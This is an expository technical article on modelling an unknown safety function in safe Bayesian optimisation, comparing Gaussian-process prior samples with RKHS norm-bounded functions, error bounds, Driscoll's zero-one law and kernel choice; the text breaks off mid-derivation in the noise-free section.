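# Gaussian-process prior samples and RKHS functions as models of an unknown safety function

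## The unknown safety function and two ways to model it

Safe exploration is the problem of improving a system by trial and error when some of the trials would damage it. Many safe exploration algorithms use Gaussian-process regression, which estimates an unknown function from a few noisy measurements and gives an uncertainty for the estimate at every input. These algorithms try an untested action only if its estimated safety, minus a margin for the uncertainty, is still high enough. The required margin depends on what one assumes about the unknown function. Some authors treat it as a random draw from a probability distribution over functions, while others treat it as a fixed function whose size, by a particular measure, is below a known limit.

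A typical task is tuning a flight controller. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) tuned the control laws of a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, on the real vehicle. The controller has a handful of adjustable parameters, and the only way to evaluate a setting is to fly the vehicle with it. A controller that reacts very strongly to errors may follow the desired path closely but still overshoot and break the vehicle's limits. The engineer would like to find the best setting without crashing the vehicle during the search.

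An input x is one setting of the parameters, and D is the set of all inputs under consideration. The safety function f gives each input a safety value f(x); for a robot near an obstacle, this could be the smallest distance to the obstacle during the run. An input is safe if f(x) ≥ h, where h is a threshold that the engineer fixes in advance. The function f is unknown, and a trial at x returns only a noisy measurement y = f(x) + ε, because sensors err and no two runs are identical. The search starts from an initial safe set S₀ of inputs already known to be safe. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), S₀ contains only the controller that the vehicle starts with, and the safety function is the controller's performance.

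The engineer cannot safely move beyond S₀ on measurements alone, because however many settings have proved safe, an arbitrary function could still drop sharply between two of them. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the more general point that nobody can certify any policy as safe without structural assumptions about the unknown dynamics. The methods discussed here get that structure from a kernel.

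### Kernels and the regression formulas

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that expresses how strongly the values of f at two inputs go together. It has to be symmetric, and for any inputs x₁, …, xₙ and any numbers c₁, …, cₙ the double sum Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢcⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) must not be negative. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²),

in which the lengthscale ℓ sets how far apart two inputs can lie and still have similar values. With ℓ = 1, the kernel is 1 for identical inputs, about 0.61 at distance 1 and about 0.01 at distance 3. The Matérn kernels, another common family, have an extra parameter for smoothness and suit rougher functions.

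A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its mean is usually taken to be zero, and the kernel k then specifies its distribution completely, because k(x, x′) is the covariance of f(x) and f(x′). The Gaussian-process prior is this distribution before any data are observed, and a prior sample is one function drawn from it.

After t measurements y₁, …, yₜ at inputs x₁, …, xₜ, regression yields an estimate μₜ(x), the posterior mean, and a pointwise uncertainty σₜ(x), the posterior standard deviation:

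μₜ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ yₜ

σₜ(x)² = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ kₜ(x)

Here Kₜ is the matrix of kernel values between the measured inputs, kₜ(x) is the column of kernel values between those inputs and x, yₜ is the column of measurements, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the noise variance the user enters.

Suppose the threshold is h = 0, the lengthscale is 1, λ is 0.01, and a single trial at x = 0 has returned y = 1. At the untested input x = 0.4, the formulas give a posterior mean of 0.914 and a posterior standard deviation of 0.395. If the margin is two standard deviations, the lower edge of the band is about 0.12, so the algorithm may try x = 0.4. If the margin is three, the lower edge is about −0.27, so it may not. The decision therefore depends on the multiplier of σₜ(x), which the formulas do not specify.

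With the kernel and λ fixed, σₜ depends only on where the trials took place, not on the measured values. Wild measurements therefore change μₜ, which shifts the middle of the band, but they don't change the band's width. This also matters for safety, because the band won't widen if f is much rougher than the kernel implies.

### The kernel's own space of functions

The same kernel also defines a set of functions without using probability. Fixing the second argument of k at an input z gives a function of the first argument, k(·, z). For the squared-exponential kernel, this function is a bump centred at z. The reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of k consists of all finite weighted sums of these functions, together with the limits of sequences of such sums that converge in the norm defined below. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues,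 2025) gives the full construction. Every kernel has exactly one RKHS, so choosing a kernel determines the space.

The name comes from the reproducing property. The space has an inner product ⟨·,·⟩ under which

f(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x)⟩

for every f in the space and every input x. Evaluating a function at a point thus amounts to taking its inner product with the bump at that point. The RKHS norm is ‖f‖ = √⟨f, f⟩, and for a finite kernel sum f = Σᵢ αᵢ k(·, xᵢ) it has a closed form:

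‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A two-term example shows what the RKHS norm measures. For the squared-exponential kernel with ℓ = 1 and centers at 0 and 1, k(0, 1) ≈ 0.607. The sum k(·, 0) + k(·, 1) has squared norm 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.607 ≈ 3.21, so its norm is about 1.79. The difference k(·, 0) − k(·, 1) has squared norm 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.607 ≈ 0.79, so its norm is about 0.89. The difference has the smaller norm because it is a much lower curve, peaking at about 0.56 while the sum peaks at about 1.76. Scaled to the same height as the sum, the difference has norm 2.80, which is larger than the sum's because the difference swings from positive to negative within about one lengthscale. The RKHS norm therefore grows with a function's amplitude and with its roughness relative to the kernel.

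Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) point out in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* that the closed form for the norm does not help with a general member of the RKHS, which need not be a finite kernel sum. An unknown safety function is not given as a list of weights. The posterior mean, however, is always a finite kernel sum, with weights (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹yₜ, so it lies in the RKHS whatever one assumes about f.

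### Two assumptions and one form of guarantee

The Bayesian model treats the unknown function f as a sample from a Gaussian-process prior. In *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019) centrally assume that this prior has mean zero and kernel k, and that the measurement noise is independent and Gaussian.

In the frequentist view, f is a fixed function in the RKHS of k, and the user knows a number B with ‖f‖ ≤ B, so f lies in the norm ball of radius B. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026) make this assumption in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* and describe it as common in the literature. The noise need not be Gaussian, but most results require it to be sub-Gaussian, meaning roughly that its tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's.

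The difference is already visible in what a safe setting implies about its neighbour. Take two inputs 0.1 apart under the squared-exponential kernel with ℓ = 1. If f lies in the norm ball, the reproducing property and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality give

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ B √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)),

and the root comes to about 0.1. With B = 2, then, f cannot change by more than 0.2 between the two inputs. If f is a prior sample, f(x) − f(x′) is a Gaussian variable whose standard deviation is that same root, 0.1. A change of more than 0.2 is now possible and has a probability of a little under 5%. One number serves in one case as a hard limit per unit of norm and in the other as a typical size.

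Both assumptions lead to guarantees of the same form. For a chosen δ between 0 and 1, say 0.05, there are multipliers βₜ such that

P( |f(x) − μₜ(x)| ≤ βₜ σₜ(x) for all x in D and all t ≥ 1 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, f stays within the multiplier times the posterior standard deviation of the posterior mean, everywhere and at all times. Both "alls" are necessary. The algorithm looks over the whole set D for inputs that seem safe, and it does so again after every trial, so a bound that is good for one input at one moment would soon let a mistake through. (Some results depart slightly from this form. Lederer and colleagues add a small term to cover the gaps between grid points, and Teutsch and colleagues split the half-width into a part for unexplored inputs and a part for noise.)

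The Bayesian and frequentist multipliers depend on different quantities. For a finite set of inputs, *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) derives a Bayesian multiplier from the number of inputs, the round t and δ. If f is a prior sample and the noise is Gaussian as assumed, then f(x) given the data is Gaussian with mean μₜ(x) and standard deviation σₜ(x), so one can bound the probability that f(x) lies outside its interval at each input and round, then add up these bounds. This argument does not apply when f is fixed. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) uses a frequentist multiplier equal to B plus a term that depends on the noise level, δ and the inputs measured so far.

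Wenzel and colleagues hold that in control a fixed but unknown function is often a more appropriate model than a random one. This seems right for a single quadrotor on a bench, whose dynamics are fixed. But that approach requires B, a bound on the function's RKHS norm, and Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, report that engineers cannot currently derive such a bound from the prior knowledge they usually have. Lederer and colleagues turn to the Bayesian assumption partly because the constants in the frequentist bounds are so hard to obtain. However, a user who makes the Bayesian assumption has to justify an entire probability distribution over functions, which is not obviously easier than justifying B.

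### What 1 − δ means for a fleet of machines

In the Bayesian reading, the probability P in the guarantee is taken over both the draw of f and the noise. In the frequentist reading, f is fixed, so P is taken only over the noise and any randomness in the choice of trials.

Suppose a factory tunes 1,000 machines with the same algorithm, the same kernel and δ = 0.05. Small differences in manufacture give each machine its own safety function f. We say that a machine fails if f leaves the band at any input at any time. The guarantee then no longer protects that machine, though this may not cause an accident, since the error may lie on the harmless side or at an input that nobody tries. Let p(f) be the probability, over the noise alone, that a machine with safety function f fails.

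If the machines' safety functions are prior samples, the Bayesian guarantee is that the mean of p(f) over the prior is at most 0.05, so the factory should expect at most 50 failures. The mean would be the same if every machine failed in one tuning run out of twenty, or if 950 machines never failed and 50 failed every time. An engineer with one of those 50 gains nothing by starting again with fresh measurements, because the failures are caused by that machine's f rather than by the noise. The guarantee still implies that no more than one machine in ten can have a failure probability of one half or higher, since otherwise the mean would exceed 0.05.

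The frequentist guarantee bounds the worst case by requiring p(f) ≤ 0.05 for every f in the norm ball. In the long run, each machine with ‖f‖ ≤ B fails in at most 5% of its runs, regardless of how the factory obtained it. Berkenkamp and colleagues remark that an adversary could choose the function, as long as its norm is at most B. The guarantee does not cover machines with ‖f‖ > B.

In practice, failure rates can vary greatly from one function to another. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, generated 100 fixed functions of RKHS norm 10, simulated 10,000 noisy data sets for each, and set the multiplier to 2, a popular rule of thumb. On average, a function left its band in 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is about 4,450, which would require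 every function to fail either always or never. The experiment refutes neither guarantee, because the functions were not prior samples and the multiplier did not come from a theorem. But it shows that an average failure rate can be a poor guide to the failure rate of the particular function an engineer has.

If all 1,000 machines come off one line and share practically the same f, the factory effectively has one sample from the prior. The expected share of failures is still at most 5%, but the actual share may be close to zero or close to 100%. This doesn't affect the frequentist bound, which applies to each machine separately.

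The frequentist guarantee does not include the Bayesian one, even though it looks stronger. For the usual kernels, a prior sample lies outside the RKHS with probability one, so the frequentist guarantee almost surely covers none of the functions drawn from the prior. Conversely, the prior gives the whole norm ball probability zero, so a Bayesian band could miss every function in the ball without raising its failure probability averaged over the prior. Srinivas and colleagues prove a theorem under each assumption and note that neither assumption encompasses the other.

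### Why the readings are easy to confuse

Little on the surface of a safe-exploration method reveals which assumption its author has made. The kernel is the same, and so are the regression formulas. Someone who has never heard of Gaussian processes can arrive at μₜ by kernel ridge regression, that is, by looking in the RKHS for the function g that minimises

Σᵢ (g(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖g‖²,

a trade-off between fitting the data and keeping the norm small. As Teutsch and colleagues set out, the minimiser is exactly the posterior mean, with λ now a penalty on roughness instead of a noise variance. The picture is the same as well: a curve for the estimate, a shaded band around it, and a line for the true function running (one hopes) inside the band.

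The terminology adds to the confusion. Papers on SafeOpt, a widely used safe-exploration algorithm, describe it as Bayesian optimisation and use the terms "prior" and "posterior", but its safety theorem concerns a fixed function in a norm ball. Authors also disagree about whether the Gaussian-process model is correct when f belongs to the RKHS. Srinivas and colleagues call the algorithm's Gaussian-process prior misspecified when f is an arbitrary member of the RKHS, whereas *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) calls the model well specified when f lies in the RKHS and its norm is within a known bound.

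## Why prior samples fall outside the kernel's function space

For the usual kernels, prior samples and RKHS functions are both infinite sums of the same basis functions. They differ only in the coefficients, which must tend to zero in an RKHS function but don't in a prior sample. This is easiest to see with the periodic Sobolev kernel, whose basis functions are the sines and cosines of an ordinary Fourier series.

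### One Fourier series with two kinds of coefficient

Suppose that the parameter to tune is an angle, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so that 0 and 1 are the same setting. For a whole number s ≥ 1, the periodic Sobolev kernel of order s is

k(x, x′) = 1 + 2 Σⱼ j⁻²ˢ cos(2πj(x − x′)),

where j runs over 1, 2, 3 and so on. A wave of frequency j completes j cycles between 0 and 1, and a larger s gives the high frequencies less weight. Kanagawa and colleagues use this kernel as a running example. The addition formula for the cosine splits each term into a product of cosines plus a product of sines, which puts the kernel in the form

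k(x, x′) = Σᵢ ρᵢ φᵢ(x) φᵢ(x′).

Here φ₁ is the constant 1, with weight ρ₁ = 1. Each frequency j adds two functions, √2 cos(2πjx) and √2 sin(2πjx), both with weight j⁻²ˢ. The functions are orthonormal, because the factor √2 makes the square of each one integrate to 1 over the interval and the product of any two different ones integrates to 0. This is called a Mercer expansion, and the functions φᵢ and weights ρᵢ are its eigenfunctions and eigenvalues. Every continuous kernel on a closed and bounded set of inputs has a Mercer expansion, although the eigenfunctions are seldom as simple as sines and cosines.

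The RKHS consists of the functions

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ √ρᵢ φᵢ(x) with Σᵢ aᵢ² < ∞,

and that last sum is the squared norm ‖f‖². The reproducing property is easy to check. The function k(·, x) has the coefficients √ρᵢ φᵢ(x), and multiplying these by the aᵢ and adding up gives f(x).

This norm is larger for faster waves of the same height. The wave A sin(2πjx) has norm A jˢ/√2, so with s = 2 and height A = 1, the norm is 0.71 for one cycle and 71 for ten. A norm ball of radius B = 10 contains the ten-cycle wave only up to a height of 0.14.

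A prior sample has the same form with random coefficients,

F(x) = Σᵢ Zᵢ √ρᵢ φᵢ(x),

where the Zᵢ are independent standard Gaussian variables. This is the Karhunen–Loève expansion. It has the right covariance, because independence removes all the cross terms from the average of F(x)F(x′) and leaves Σᵢ ρᵢφᵢ(x)φᵢ(x′), which is the kernel. The values of F are finite as well. At every input the variance is 1 + 2 Σⱼ j⁻²ˢ, or about 4.29 for s = 1 and 3.16 for s = 2.

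The coefficients aᵢ = 1/i give a function in the RKHS, with squared norm 1.64. The coefficients aᵢ = 1/√i give a function outside it, because the sum of 1/i diverges. Gaussian coefficients do not shrink as the frequency increases, and about a third of them exceed 1 in absolute value even at high frequencies.

In terms of derivatives, ‖f‖² for this kernel is the square of f's average over the interval plus (2π)⁻²ˢ times the integral of the squared s-th derivative. In a prior sample, each of the infinitely many waves contributes the same amount to that integral on average, so the integral's expected value is infinite.

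### From a growing average to a proof

Let Fₘ be the sum of the first m terms of the expansion of F. Its squared norm is Z₁² + … + Zₘ², which has mean m, so the mean goes to infinity as m grows. Kanagawa and colleagues warn that this does not prove that F has infinite norm, and they trace the argument that it does to a 1990 book by Wahba.

The difficulty they point out is that Fₘ converges to F in mean square at each input, which is weaker than convergence in the RKHS norm. Under this weaker convergence, the norms can go to infinity even when the limit has a finite norm. With s = 2, for example, the wave (√2/j) cos(2πjx) has norm j and height √2/j. As j grows, the norms go to infinity while the waves converge to the zero function, which has norm zero.

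The probabilistic argument also has a gap, because a random quantity can have an infinite mean and still always be finite. For example, a lottery that pays 2ⁿ with probability 2⁻ⁿ for each n ≥ 1 has an infinite mean payout, but every payout is finite.

Because the φᵢ are orthonormal, multiplying F by φᵢ, integrating over the interval and dividing by √ρᵢ gives Zᵢ. If F were in the RKHS, the same calculation would give its RKHS coefficients aᵢ, whose squares have a finite sum. So F can belong to the RKHS only if Σᵢ Zᵢ² is finite. But the Zᵢ² are independent and each has mean 1, so by the strong law of large numbers the average of the first m of them tends to 1 with probability one. Their sum therefore grows like m, so with probability one Σᵢ Zᵢ² is infinite and F lies outside the RKHS.

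A sample also exceeds any given norm bound early in the series. If the bound is B = 10, the squared coefficients can add up to at most 100. In a prior sample, the first 200 squared coefficients add up to about 200, and the probability that they add up to 100 or less is below one in a hundred million.

The proof works for every continuous kernel with infinitely many nonzero eigenvalues on a closed and bounded set. It fails when there are only finitely many, because the conflict between the two assumptions about f comes entirely from the infinite tail of the series. For example, the kernel k(x, x′) = 1 + xx′ has only two nonzero eigenvalues. Its RKHS contains the straight lines a + bx, with squared norm a² + b², and its prior samples are also straight lines, with Gaussian intercept and slope. A norm ball with B = 3 contains 98.9% of the samples, so the two assumptions nearly coincide. Every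 sample also has finite norm on a finite grid of inputs, because the kernel has only finitely many eigenvalues there.

### The zero-one law

Driscoll's zero-one law determines whether prior samples from k lie in a larger RKHS. It applies to any kernel r whose RKHS contains the RKHS of k. The criterion is the sum of the squared norms, measured in the RKHS of r, of an orthonormal basis of the RKHS of k, such as the functions √ρᵢ φᵢ. If this sum is finite, the inclusion of the RKHS of k in the RKHS of r is called Hilbert–Schmidt, and a prior sample from k lies in the RKHS of r with probability one. If the sum is infinite, the probability is zero.

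With r = k, every basis function has norm 1, so the total is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite and gives the same result as the previous argument. If r has the same eigenfunctions as k but larger eigenvalues γᵢ, the total is Σᵢ ρᵢ/γᵢ. The ratio γᵢ/ρᵢ then has to grow without limit, and fast enough for its reciprocals to have a finite sum, so making each γᵢ a thousand times ρᵢ is not enough.

This case also shows why the probability that a sample lies in the new space must be either zero or one. The sample's squared norm in that space is Σᵢ Zᵢ²ρᵢ/γᵢ, and changing finitely many of the Zᵢ doesn't affect whether this sum converges. Since the Zᵢ are independent, any event that is unaffected by such changes has probability zero or one.

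Parzen stated the result for a kernel's own RKHS in 1961, and Kallianpur proved it in 1970. Driscoll considered other RKHSs in 1973. His original condition, which *Scale estimation and rate-unbiasedness for Gaussian processes under smoothness misspecification* (2021) restates, concerns the trace of K_N R_N⁻¹ as N grows, where K_N and R_N are the matrices of values of the kernels k and r at N inputs. When r = k, the trace is N. Driscoll assumed a continuous kernel and continuous samples, and Lukić and Beder proved the law under weaker conditions in 2001. The latest extension, *Gaussian Processes with Sample Paths in Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces* (Karvonen and a co-author, 2026), replaces the larger Hilbert space with a Banach space, which has a norm but need not have an inner product.

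Samples from the posterior also lie outside the RKHS when the data are noisy. Conditioning on the measurements reweights the functions in the prior by how well they fit, and reweighting cannot give positive probability to a set that had none. A posterior sample is the posterior mean, which lies in the RKHS, plus a random part that is too rough to lie in it, so their sum is also outside.

It is easy to overlook that prior samples fall outside the kernel's function space, because people plot the posterior mean. *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2018) quotes a 1998 remark by Neal about the same confusion. Neal's example was the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, with kernel exp(−|x − x′|). Its samples are nowhere differentiable, while the posterior mean consists of smooth pieces that meet at the data points. A user who believes in the prior should expect f to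 look like the samples, even though the best estimate of f is smoother.

Prior samples can come arbitrarily close to RKHS functions, even though they lie in the RKHS with probability zero. The topological support of the prior is the set of functions whose every neighbourhood has positive probability, where the distance between two functions is the largest gap between their values. As Karvonen (2021) recalls in *Small Sample Spaces for Gaussian Processes*, the support is the closure of the RKHS under this distance. So a sample has a positive (perhaps tiny) probability of staying within 0.001 of any given RKHS function. For the squared-exponential and Matérn kernels on a closed and bounded domain, the support contains every continuous function. However, it describes the samples themselves poorly. The support of the squared-exponential prior contains |x|, which has a corner at zero, although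 every sample from that prior is smooth.

### How much rougher the samples are

Raising the eigenvalues to a power θ between 0 and 1 gives a convenient family of larger spaces. It makes the small eigenvalues larger, which admits rougher functions. When the new kernel is finite at every input, the resulting space is the θ-th power of the RKHS. The sum in the zero-one law becomes Σᵢ ρᵢ^(1−θ), so the largest θ for which it converges measures how close the samples come to the original space.

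For the periodic Sobolev kernel, the θ-th power of the order-s space is the space of order sθ, and a sample's mean squared norm in that space is finite exactly when sθ < s − 1/2. With s = 2, RKHS functions have a square-integrable second derivative, while samples lie only in the spaces of order below 1.5. A sample's mean squared norm is 1 + 2 Σⱼ j⁻² ≈ 4.29 in the space of order 1, but its norm is infinite in the space of order 2.

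Brownian motion on the interval from 0 to 1, with kernel min(x, x′), has the same half-order gap. Its RKHS consists of the functions that start at zero and have a square-integrable derivative, with squared norm equal to the integral of f′². Its samples are continuous but nowhere differentiable. *Sample Path Regularity of Gaussian Processes from the Covariance Kernel* (Da Costa, Pförtner and colleagues, 2023) derives their exact roughness from the kernel. Over a short distance h, a sample changes by at most order h^γ for every γ below 1/2, but for no γ above 1/2.

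RKHS functions make large changes less often than prior samples do. Suppose an RKHS function f changes by √h over an interval of length h. Its average slope there is 1/√h, so this change adds at least 1 to ‖f‖², however short the interval is. If ‖f‖ ≤ 2, f can change this much on at most four such intervals. With h = 0.001, that is four out of a thousand, while a Brownian sample typically changes by about this much on all thousand. An RKHS function can be as steep as a sample over a short stretch, but not across the whole domain.

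For Matérn kernels, the gap in smoothness between prior samples and RKHS functions grows with d, the number of parameters being tuned. If the kernel has smoothness parameter ν, its RKHS is the Sobolev space of order ν + d/2, up to an equivalent norm. Roughly, functions in this space have square-integrable derivatives up to that order, which can be fractional. Prior samples lie in the Sobolev space of every order below ν, but not in those of order ν or higher.

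| ν | d | Sobolev order of the RKHS | Sobolev orders of the samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/2 | 2 | 2.5 | every order below 1.5 |
| 5/2 | 2 | 3.5 | every order below 2.5 |
| 3/2 | 6 | 4.5 | every order below 1.5 |
| 5/2 | 6 | 5.5 | every order below 2.5 |

An engineer who tunes six parameters with ν = 5/2 thus assumes 5.5 square-integrable derivatives in the frequentist reading and slightly under 2.5 in the Bayesian one. The difference is smaller in terms of ordinary derivatives. Da Costa and colleagues prove that samples with ν = 5/2 are twice continuously differentiable and no more, whatever the dimension. Some RKHS functions are no smoother than that at isolated points, but the extra d/2 orders limit how much of the domain can be this rough, just as the norm does for Brownian motion. The limit is more severe in six dimensions than in two because there is much more room for roughness.

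Choosing a rougher kernel doesn't always remove the discrepancy. A Sobolev space is an RKHS only if its order exceeds d/2, because otherwise a function's value at a single point is not well defined. With six parameters, the order has to exceed 3. An engineer who believes that f has about 2.5 derivatives in the Sobolev sense can express this under the Bayesian reading by setting ν = 5/2, but not by choosing a Sobolev RKHS in six dimensions.

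### Samples that are analytic and still outside

With the squared-exponential kernel, the samples are as smooth as anyone could wish, and they still miss the RKHS. For one input and lengthscale 1, multiplying out the square in the exponent gives

exp(−(x − x′)²/2) = exp(−x²/2) exp(−x′²/2) exp(xx′).

The Taylor series of exp(xx′) is Σⱼ xʲx′ʲ/j!, with j now starting at 0. Each term is a function of x times the same function of x′, so the kernel equals Σⱼ ψⱼ(x)ψⱼ(x′) with

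ψⱼ(x) = exp(−x²/2) xʲ/√(j!).

The functions ψⱼ form an orthonormal basis of the RKHS, and a prior sample is

F(x) = exp(−x²/2) Σⱼ Zⱼ xʲ/√(j!).

*Sharp Asymptotic Theory of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Processes* (2026) carries out this derivation for any number of inputs. The largest of the first j Gaussian coefficients grows about as fast as √(2 log j), while √(j!) grows faster than any power xʲ. So with probability one the power series converges for every x, and F is analytic, with a Taylor series around any point that reproduces it everywhere. In principle, knowing F exactly on any interval, however short, would determine all its other values.

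The same argument shows that F is outside the RKHS. A function in the RKHS has the same form as F, but with coefficients aⱼ whose squares have a finite sum. An analytic function has only one power series, so if F were in the RKHS, each aⱼ would have to equal Zⱼ, but the sum of the Zⱼ² is infinite.

The terms that make F's squared norm infinite barely affect its values. On the interval from −1 to 1, the terms from j = 20 onwards together have a standard deviation below a billionth at every input, yet each adds one unit, on average, to the squared norm.

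Powers of the RKHS are too coarse to measure a gap this small, since Kanagawa and colleagues prove that samples from the squared-exponential prior lie in the θ-th power for every θ below 1. Karvonen measures it more finely by multiplying the squared length of each basis function by its own factor αⱼ, which need not be a power of an eigenvalue. The samples lie in the enlarged space exactly when Σⱼ 1/αⱼ is finite. For the basis ψⱼ, the factors αⱼ = j + 1 are too small and αⱼ = (j + 1)² are large enough. None of these enlarged spaces is the smallest that contains the samples, because for any convergent series another converges more slowly.

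### Does the gap matter for a safety guarantee?

Kanagawa and colleagues conclude in their 2018 review that in practice "one should not worry too much" about samples falling outside the squared-exponential RKHS. They describe the samples as lying in an "infinitesimally small shell" around that space. They make an explicit exception for Matérn kernels, whose RKHS functions have only finite smoothness. In their later monograph, they write more mildly that a squared-exponential sample has very similar properties to the RKHS functions.

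There is a strong case that f lying outside the RKHS does not harm the estimate of f. Known convergence rates for Sobolev functions imply that the posterior mean can approach f at the best possible rate even when f is d/2 orders too rough for the RKHS. This is possible because functions in the RKHS can still approximate f well enough.

A safety guarantee, however, uses the norm itself. The frequentist multiplier contains B, an upper bound on ‖f‖, but ‖f‖ is infinite for a prior sample. The review's bound for noise-free data limits the error at x to ‖f‖ times the posterior standard deviation, so for a prior sample the band is infinitely wide. An engineer who enters B = 10 therefore assumes something false for practically every sample, and the same is true of B = 1,000. The resulting band may well contain f, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

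One could defend the remark by applying the theorem to a truncated sample, which does lie in the RKHS, and allowing for the remainder separately. Whether this is practical depends on the kernel. Suppose the remainder's standard deviation must be at most 0.01 at every input. For the squared-exponential kernel with lengthscale 1 on the interval from −1 to 1, seven terms are enough, and the truncated sample has a norm of about 2.6. The periodic Sobolev kernel of order 2 needs 39 terms, and the norm is about 6.2. With order 1, it needs about 40,000 terms and the norm is about 200, and a multiplier that large would make the band useless.

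For the squared-exponential kernel on a small domain, the advice not to worry can be justified. Keeping 20 terms leaves a remainder below a billionth, and B = 5.6 then covers 95% of the truncated samples. This guarantee differs from the published one because B now depends on how many terms are kept, and the failure probability must include the remaining 5% of samples. The user must also trust the prior, which the frequentist reading was supposed to make unnecessary.

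The squared-exponential kernel, also called the Gaussian kernel, is itself a further reason for caution. The samples come so close to the RKHS only because both consist of analytic functions, and Karvonen and Oates (2026) argue in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* that the function being modelled is rarely if ever analytic. In one of their examples, noise-free data cover only the corner [1, 2]² of the square [−2, 2]², and the lengthscale is 2. With Matérn kernels of smoothness 1/2 and 3/2, the posterior variance rises quickly outside the corner. With the squared-exponential kernel, it is essentially zero on the neighbouring square [0, 1]², which contains no data. They warn that such overconfidence could be disastrous in safety-critical applications, and that estimating the lengthscale from the data does not solve the problem.

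Safe exploration is close to this situation by design, since the first trials all lie in or near the small set S₀ and the algorithm extrapolates outwards from there. Measurement noise weakens the effect because it limits how much one can infer from the data about distant inputs. Karvonen and Oates still advise against the kernel for which one can ignore the gap between samples and RKHS functions, and recommend a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 or 5/2 unless there is very strong prior information. For those Matérn kernels the gap is d/2 orders of smoothness, and the 2018 remark expressly does not apply.

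### Processes whose samples no RKHS contains

If samples from k are too rough for k's own RKHS, one possible fix is to keep the prior and compute the norm in the larger RKHS of a rougher kernel. The zero-one law can be used to check whether a particular candidate RKHS is large enough, but not whether a suitable one exists. Steinwart (2026), in *When does a Gaussian process have its paths in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space?*, settles the existence question for many common processes and shows that for some of them no such RKHS exists.

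Samples from k can lie in the RKHS of a bounded kernel r only if the eigenvalues ρᵢ of k satisfy Σᵢ √ρᵢ < ∞. If the samples lie in that RKHS, the zero-one law implies that the inclusion of the RKHS of k in that of r is Hilbert–Schmidt. The inclusion of the RKHS of r in the space of square-integrable functions is also Hilbert–Schmidt, because r is bounded. The composition of the two inclusions is therefore trace class, which means that its singular values √ρᵢ have a finite sum. Conversely, if the sum is finite and the eigenfunctions have a common bound, the power θ = 1/2 of the RKHS of k contains the samples.

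For the periodic Sobolev kernel, √ρᵢ is j⁻ˢ, so the sum is finite for s = 2 and infinite for s = 1. For Brownian motion, the eigenvalues are 1/((i − 1/2)²π²), and the sum of their square roots diverges slowly, like the harmonic series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. Steinwart shows that no RKHS contains the samples of Brownian motion, the Brownian bridge or the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. Fractional Brownian motion is a variant whose roughness depends on the Hurst index. Its samples fit into an RKHS exactly when the index exceeds 1/2, and ordinary Brownian motion is the boundary case, with index 1/2.

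Samples from a Matérn prior over functions of d parameters lie in some RKHS exactly when ν > d/2. With two parameters, ν = 3/2 and ν = 5/2 both qualify. For ν = 5/2, the samples lie in the Sobolev spaces of order between 1 and 2.5, so we can model f as both a prior sample and an RKHS function if we measure its norm in one of those spaces. With six parameters, ν must exceed 3, so 3/2 and 5/2, the defaults that Karvonen and Oates recommend, both fail. An engineer who uses a Matérn prior with ν = 5/2 for a function f of six controller gains cannot make a norm-based theorem apply by switching kernels, because f has infinite norm in every RKHS under that prior.

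For product kernels, the condition does not depend on the dimension. A product kernel multiplies one-dimensional kernels, one for each parameter, and Steinwart proves that the condition then requires only that each factor's RKHS have Sobolev order above 1. A one-dimensional Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 has an RKHS of order 2, so the product of six of them satisfies the condition. The ordinary six-dimensional Matérn kernel with the same ν, which depends only on the distance between two inputs, does not satisfy it.

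## Measurements without noise: the same band derived twice

For the usual kernels, a Gaussian-process prior sample almost surely lies outside every RKHS norm ball. Yet when the measurements are exact, the Gaussian-process prior and the RKHS norm bound give the same estimate of f and the same pointwise measure of its error. They differ in the multiplier applied to that error measure, and in whether the measured values can change the multiplier.

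Exact measurements are unrealistic for a quadrotor in flight, but Kanagawa and colleagues point to very accurate instruments and to computer experiments, where a simulator returns f(x) itself. In the regression formulas, λ is then zero. The posterior mean μₙ passes through all n measured values, and the posterior standard deviation σₙ is zero at the measured inputs. (The formulas then need distinct inputs and an invertible kernel matrix.)

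### Average error and worst error

We can estimate f(x) at an untested input x by a weighted sum of the measured values, with any weights w₁, …, wₙ. The error is f(x) − Σᵢ wᵢ f(xᵢ).

If f is a prior sample, this error is a Gaussian variable with mean zero. Multiplying out its square and taking the average gives

k(x, x) − 2 Σᵢ wᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

If f is a fixed function in the RKHS, the reproducing property turns the error into an inner product ⟨f, r⟩, where

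r = k(·, x) − Σᵢ wᵢ k(·, xᵢ).

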